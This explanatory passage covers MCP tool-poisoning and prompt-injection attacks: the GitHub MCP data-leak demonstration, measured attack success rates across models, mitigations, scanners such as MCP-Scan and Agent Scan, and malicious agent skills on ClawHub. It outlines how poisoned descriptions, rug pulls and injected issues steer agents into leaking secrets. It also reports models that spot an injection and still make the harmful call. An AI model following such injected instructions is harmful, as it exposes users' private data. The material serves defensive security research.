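Milanta and Beurer-Kellner described the GitHub case as a "critical vulnerability" in the MCP server, but wrote that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub couldn't fix the problem alone. Several commenters on Hacker News objected to words such as "exploit". They argued that the user had given the agent a token (an access credential) for the whole account and should have expected it to use that access. The attack would have failed with a token limited to a single repository, which GitHub offers. Others blamed users who let agents act without confirmation.

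Beurer-Kellner agreed in the discussion that overly broad tokens were part of the problem, but said people want general agents they don't have to unlock one repository at a time. Other commenters said GitHub's detailed permissions were so hard to configure that they gave up and created tokens with access to everything.

The press took a middle position. Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* noted that the attack used no bug in the server and relied on a careless user, but considered such carelessness realistic and criticised MCP for neglecting security. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* said that asking users to confirm calls only protects those who check every detail, which is tiring when an agent makes many calls. It also noted that Invariant Labs was promoting its own products as a partial fix.

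As the critics said, a narrower token would have prevented this leak, but it doesn't help a user who needs the agent to work with public issues and private code in the same session. Willison had written in April that developers had known about prompt injection, the underlying problem, for more than two and a half years, and that it affects any model with tools and untrusted input, with or without MCP. Invariant Labs described tool poisoning as a specialized form of indirect prompt injection. Its contribution was to show specific ways MCP made such attacks easier to carry out and harder for users to notice.

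### What GitHub changed

In August 2025 GitHub began scanning tool call inputs on its hosted MCP server for passwords, access keys and other secrets in public repositories. The server blocks a call if it finds one, although most users can override the block. GitHub acknowledged that the check doesn't stop leaks of other private information, so it probably wouldn't have stopped the demonstration, which leaked a salary, travel plans and the names of repositories.

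In December GitHub added two more protections. The server now removes invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests by default. This makes it harder to hide an injection from people, but doesn't remove visible instructions like those in the demonstration. The other protection, lockdown mode, applies to public repositories and withholds from the agent anything written by people who don't have permission to change the code. It would have blocked the malicious issue. Users have to switch it on, though, and an agent in lockdown mode can't help a maintainer deal with bug reports from the public. DevClass had called an earlier proposal for such a filter "interesting but crude" for that reason.

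Lockdown mode later turned out to have a bug. The security company Positive Technologies reported in its entry *PT-2026-52644* (2026) that a server shared by several users could use the first user's credentials, instead of the requester's, to check whether to trust a contributor. Version 1.1.2 fixed this.

### How often does tool poisoning work?

Invariant Labs showed that each attack could work on a setup the company had chosen, but reported no success rates. Wang and colleagues made the first large measurement in August 2025. They took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, added a poisoned tool description to the model's input, and recorded the tool calls the model wrote in response to an ordinary request. Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average, and in 72.8% for the most vulnerable model, OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer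 than 3% of cases.

The most effective attacks, which succeeded 46.7% of the time, changed an argument in a tool call the user had asked for, as in the email experiment. Reasoning made some models more vulnerable. Turning on Qwen3-8b's reasoning mode, for example, raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. However, Wang and colleagues didn't execute the calls, and an attack could count as a success even if the model had only asked to read a private key and hadn't sent it anywhere.

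Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, did run the tools. They tested 18 models in 12 configurations, 11 of which used a framework (software for building agents) and one of which called the model directly. Each agent had access to a legitimate server, a malicious server and a folder containing a planted secret. Across 45 attack scenarios, 22.9% of the attempts that produced a result succeeded. The rate varied enormously between models:

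| Model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Fewer than half of these successes were confirmed thefts. The planted secret reached the researchers' collection server in 255 cases, or 2.8% of all attempts with a result. That figure probably understates the danger, because in another 1,067 cases the model called a tool on the malicious server that only recorded the call. A real attacker's tool would have received whatever the call contained.

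A low rate doesn't always mean that a model recognized the attack. Attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 70.9% of the time in MCPTox but only 3.6% of the time here. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well the models completed tasks without an attack, so some may have seemed safe because they used tools badly. The best Claude results are more convincing, since Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description. But in four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the injection and still made the harmful call. The scenarios also drew on published techniques, which may have been in some models' training data.

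The frameworks offered almost no protection. None checked descriptions for hidden instructions, and nine of the 12 configurations had attack success rates between 23% and 26%. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, mainly because it rejects a tool with the same name as an existing one. Shaikh and Montaruli also built a simple scanner for suspicious descriptions, which caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions.

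An attack's success also depends on its type and on the client. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) reports average success rates from 7.69% to 70.63% for different forms of tool poisoning. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) compared seven clients on four kinds of attack and found success rates from 0% for Claude Desktop to 100% for Cursor. The 0% is weak evidence of safety because so few kinds of attack were tested. Trail of Bits had found in April 2025 that Claude Desktop did follow the company's malicious description.

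### What the MCP specification requires

The MCP specification leaves most of the protection to clients. Its November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) advises treating descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The current version (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026) makes this mandatory for annotations, optional labels that declare, for instance, that a tool only reads data. It only recommends that a person be able to refuse tool calls and that clients show a call's inputs before running it. Servers may change their list of tools over time, but *Key Changes* (2026), the maintainers' summary of the July 2026 revision, lists no requirement for clients to pin tool descriptions or ask for approval when those descriptions change.

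Shaikh and Montaruli reported five weaknesses of this kind to four organizations, which rejected all five reports. The team behind MCP's software development kit replied that "the protection against rug-pulls is host-side review of tool calls", meaning review in the user's application. The makers of the LangChain framework said their library was supposed to pass on tool information unchanged. Microsoft said the documentation for its AutoGen framework already describes MCP servers as trusted. Reviewing tool calls can stop a rug pull if the user sees the full call and understands it, but Cursor's dialogs in the first two demonstrations hid the part of the call that would have revealed the attack.

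In March 2026, MCP's maintainers wrote on the protocol's blog that five proposals for new annotations or related features were open, including one from GitHub and OpenAI for labels marking trust and sensitivity. A client could use such labels to detect when a session combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. But a malicious server can label its tools falsely, and the maintainers recommended network controls or sandboxing (running software in a restricted environment) where a user needs a guarantee.

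## What do its scanners check, and what became of them under Snyk?

On 11 April 2025, ten days after its first post on tool poisoning, Invariant Labs released MCP-Scan, a free program that checks the MCP servers a user has connected. The user runs one command, and the scan then works roughly as follows, according to Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025):

1. The program searches the computer for the configuration files of clients such as Cursor and Claude Desktop, which list the user's MCP servers.
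2. It connects to each server and asks for the tool descriptions, as a client would.
3. It runs some checks on the user's computer and sends the tools' names and descriptions to Invariant Labs, where models look for hidden instructions.
4. It looks for descriptions that refer to another server's tools, a possible sign of tool shadowing.
5. It keeps a hash of each description, so that a later scan can report a rug pull.

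The "add" tool from the Cursor experiments should be easy to catch this way, since a calculator has no reason to mention SSH keys or email addresses. But harmless descriptions can also look suspicious, such as a calendar tool's description that tells the model to look up addresses with a contacts tool first. Users can read the full descriptions with a separate command and put tools they trust on a whitelist. According to *mcp-scan*, the program's page on the Python package index (PyPI), the whitelist identifies each tool by its hash, so an approval doesn't carry over if the description changes. By default, a user's approvals also go to a shared global whitelist.

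### Proxy mode

A scan covers only descriptions, but an injection can also arrive in the data that a tool returns, so Invariant Labs added a proxy mode that checks tool calls and their results while the agent works. Invariant Labs' *Proxying with mcp-scan proxy* explains that the program rewrites the clients' configuration files so that every MCP call passes through Gateway. Gateway logs the calls and results and checks them against Guardrails rules, which can record a violation or block the call. These checks run entirely on the user's computer. When the user stops the program, it removes Gateway from the configuration files.

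In the documentation's sample log, an agent searches a server of research papers for work on LMQL and gets ten results. The proxy reports personal information in 124 places in those results, presumably mostly the authors' names. A rule that blocked all personal information would make this agent useless for finding papers.

### Limits of a scan

A scan checks the descriptions the servers offer at that moment. According to Invariant Labs' *MCP-Scan*, the scanner runs only when the user starts it, so a description that changes an hour later goes unnoticed until the next scan. Trail of Bits made a similar criticism when it announced its own program, which checks every message before it reaches the model. It compared that program with MCP-Scan's "inspect" mode, which only prints the descriptions. The full scan would catch a changed description the next time it ran, but by then the agent might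 already have used the tool.

Detecting hidden instructions also takes judgment, and the models that do it can miss an attack or flag a harmless tool. Neither the launch post nor the package page gives error rates.

Sending a public server's tool descriptions to the company matters little, but descriptions of a firm's internal tools may reveal what systems it has and how they work. Invariant Labs said it collected the descriptions, and how they changed over time, for security research, and that it didn't store the contents of tool calls. Later versions also gave each user a persistent anonymous ID, but users could opt out of sending it.

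Fetching the descriptions is itself risky. Many MCP servers are programs on the user's computer, and the scanner has to start them to read their tool descriptions. Snyk now warns in the scanner's instructions that a scan runs whatever commands the configuration file contains, and a malicious file could contain a command that steals data. The scanner therefore shows the user each command and requests permission before running it, and Snyk recommends scanning unfamiliar configurations in a sandbox. Scanning adds little risk for a server that the user's client already starts every day, but more for someone who downloads a configuration and scans it to find out whether it is safe.

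### Toxic flow analysis

None of these checks addresses the GitHub demonstration, which used only genuine tools. On 29 July 2025, a month after Snyk bought the company, Invariant Labs (2025) released a preview of toxic flow analysis, which looks for dangerous combinations of tools. The program labels each tool by whether it can bring in untrusted text, read private data or send data out. It then builds a graph of how an agent could use the tools in sequence, and scores the sequences that could cause harm.

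The labels greatly reduce the number of combinations to examine. Invariant Labs pointed out that an agent may use any combination of its tools, so a full assessment would have to consider every subset. With 20 tools there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ of them. Suppose that three of the tools can bring in untrusted text, four can read private data, two can send data out, and none has more than one of these roles. A leak like the one in the GitHub demonstration needs one tool of each kind, which leaves

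$$3 \times 4 \times 2 = 24$$

combinations. The agent can read the private data before or after the injection, as long as it sends the data last, so these make 48 sequences.

Real tools often have several roles. A tool that fetches web pages brings in untrusted text, but it can also send data out, because an injected instruction can make the agent put data in the address it requests. A tool that posts to a private Slack channel can also leak data through link previews, a risk that may be easy to overlook. If the program failed to detect one of the two ways to send data out in the example, it would miss half of the 24 combinations.

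The program looks for possible destructive actions as well as possible data leaks, and a sample scan in Snyk Labs' *Try Snyk’s Latest Innovations in AI Security* has one warning of each kind. To cause a destructive action, an attacker needs only a source of untrusted text and a tool that can, say, delete files.

The company calls these toxic flows "potential" because the program doesn't carry out an attack. The model might ignore the injection, the user might refuse the call, or an access token might not cover the private data. Many useful agents would still get a warning. For example, an assistant that reads incoming email, searches the inbox and sends replies has all three abilities. The warning can help a user decide which tools to disconnect or keep in separate sessions, but it doesn't show how likely an attack is to succeed.

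Invariant Labs described toxic flow analysis as "the first principled approach" to reducing the ways an AI application can be attacked. It published no figures on how many exploitable flows the program finds or how many of its warnings are mistaken, and nobody seems to have published an independent test since. Someone could run such a test by scanning the tool sets in AgentDojo, where researchers already know which attacks work.

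### The sale to Snyk

Snyk, a Boston company whose software finds vulnerabilities in developers' code, announced its purchase of Invariant Labs on 24 June 2025. CRN's *Snyk Strengthens Its Hand Against Emerging AI Threats With Acquisition* notes that the purchase came less than a month after Snyk launched its AI Trust Platform, a set of products for securing software written with or built on AI. Peter McKay, Snyk's chief executive, said in the announcement that customers could now use a single platform for vulnerabilities in both ordinary applications and AI agents. Snyk also presented the team as a major addition to Snyk Labs, its new research arm.

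SiliconANGLE described the deal as "not solely a talent acquisition", since Snyk also got Guardrails, Gateway, Explorer and MCP-Scan. Snyk Labs (2025) wrote that the team from DeepCode, an earlier acquisition from the same ETH group, had become the backbone of Snyk's code analysis product. It described the product as worth more than $100 million but didn't say whether this meant yearly sales. The Org's *Martin Vechev* lists Vechev as a co-founder of an earlier spin-off that Snyk acquired, presumably DeepCode.

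Snyk sometimes described Invariant's work inaccurately. Snyk Labs wrote that attackers could use weaknesses in GitHub's MCP server to execute malicious code, but Invariant's demonstration had only leaked private information.

### From MCP-Scan to Agent Scan

In August 2025, customers could run MCP-Scan as an experimental command in Snyk's software, and Snyk Labs' *How to Detect Tool Poisoning in MCP Server Security* (2025) still described it as "free and open source". Snyk later renamed it Agent Scan. Version 0.4, released with a research report in February 2026, also checks agent skills. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with code, that a user installs to let an agent do a new kind of task. Its instructions go into the model's input, as a tool description does, and the agent may also run its code.

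For *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub, a marketplace for users of the personal agent OpenClaw, and the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, a directory run by the web company Vercel. The first three checks below cover problems they considered critical.

| Check | skills.sh, top 100 | ClawHub | Confirmed malicious skills |
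|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0% | 2.6% | 91% |
| Malicious code | 0% | 5.3% | 100% |
| Suspicious downloads | 0% | 10.9% | 100% |
| Exposure to third-party content | 9% | 17.7% | 54% |

The scanner found at least one critical problem in 534 of the ClawHub skills, or 13.4%. The team confirmed by hand that 76 skills were malicious, with payloads that, for example, stole passwords or installed malware. It didn't have time to review everything the scanner flagged, so the true number could be much higher. There were fewer attackers than malicious skills, since one party had created more than 40 skills on the same pattern and the team counted renamed copies separately.

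Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reported that their critical checks caught 90–100% of the confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the 100 popular ones. The detection rate is nearly circular, because the team found the malicious skills by reviewing those the scanner had flagged. Any malicious skill that the scanner missed had little chance of entering the test set. The absence of false alarms shows that the scanner rarely flags well-made skills, but gives little idea of how many of the other 458 critical cases on ClawHub were false alarms. The team acknowledges that its accuracy figures hold only for this hand-picked set and that running the checks doesn't guarantee security.

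Snyk was much less careful in the headline of its blog post about the report, where it claimed to have found prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads, as listed on Luca Beurer-Kellner's Snyk author page. In the report, 1,467 is the number of skills with a security issue of any severity, about 37% of the total, and many of those issues are risky habits such as reading outside web pages. The body of the post gives the correct figure of 76 confirmed malicious skills.

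In June 2026, Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* reported that deliberately malicious skills had passed all three scanners used by skills.sh, including Snyk's. This outside test shows that a determined attacker can get past Snyk's scanner, but it used only a few skills written to evade detection, so it can't establish how often the scanner misses ordinary malware.

Using the scanner now requires a Snyk account. As of May 2026, Snyk's instructions require users to get an access token before running any scan, and the free plan limits the number of tests per month, according to Real Python. Snyk Labs also has a free website for checking a skill before installing it. Companies can run Agent Scan regularly on employees' computers and have it report to Evo, Snyk's product for managing the security of AI systems. This gives a security team one list of the agents, servers and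 skills that employees have installed.

The code is still public under an open-source licence, but Snyk doesn't accept outside contributions. Ecosyste.ms recorded a change to the code on 26 August 2026 and counted 2,958 GitHub stars. The old mcp-scan package is still on PyPI, but its last version is only 2.1 kB, compared with 79 kB for an earlier release, so it probably just directs users to the new program.

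### The other tools and the team

Snyk seems to have put much less work into the rest of what it bought. The 2026 instructions for Agent Scan list only the commands "scan", "inspect" and "help". They omit proxy mode, so users who follow them can check what they have installed but don't get the live monitoring that could catch an injection in a tool's output.

There is little evidence of what happened to the separate products. MeshKore's *invariant*, a software directory entry, lists the last activity on Guardrails as 12 January 2026. A November 2025 copy of Invariant Labs' GitHub page shows Explorer's latest update as 20 October. Gateway's status is unclear, though the loss of proxy mode removed one of its main uses. Snyk doesn't appear to have announced the end of any of the three, and it may have reused their code in its commercial products.

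Much of the team stayed together. The skills report has six authors, all of whom gave Snyk as their employer, and five of them appear on Invariant Labs' old team page: Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii, Milanta, Kristian Bonde Nielsen and Hemang Sarkar. In June 2026, Beurer-Kellner's personal website still described his job as working on agent security "at Invariant". It also listed two other 2026 papers, one with Tramèr on stealing data through an agent's memory and one on attacks through skill files. Fischer co-wrote the July 2025 post on toxic flows but not the skills report, and it is unclear whether he still works at Snyk. Balunović had moved to INSAIT.

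### Influence on other people's work

Others quickly adopted the company's terms. "Tool poisoning" appears in the MCP risk list from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software security risks, and in academic benchmarks such as MCPTox. The developers of MCP's software kit used "rug-pulls" when they rejected Shaikh and Montaruli's report about such attacks. Snyk credits Invariant Labs with naming both attacks, although "rug pull" was already a common term for cryptocurrency projects whose founders disappear with the investors' money.

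The company's influence on other security tools is harder to trace. Trail of Bits named MCP-Scan as an alternative to its own program but had been studying the same weakness independently. Cisco, Gen, Socket and VirusTotal now scan skills too. Trail of Bits attributes the arrival of such scanners to a series of compromises and attack demonstrations, which no single company can take credit for. The clearest case of direct use is skills.sh, which shows the results of Snyk's scanner to people choosing a skill. Snyk says its purchase of Invariant Labs powers its research on agents.

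There is far less evidence that users are safer. GitHub stars measure interest in a scanner, and neither Invariant Labs nor Snyk has published figures on how often it stopped an attack on a real user. When the skills report came out, eight of the 76 malicious skills could still be installed from ClawHub, and the report doesn't specify how many of the other 68 had disappeared because of Snyk's work. Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of agent frameworks showed that developers have also been slow to build in the protections Invariant Labs recommended.
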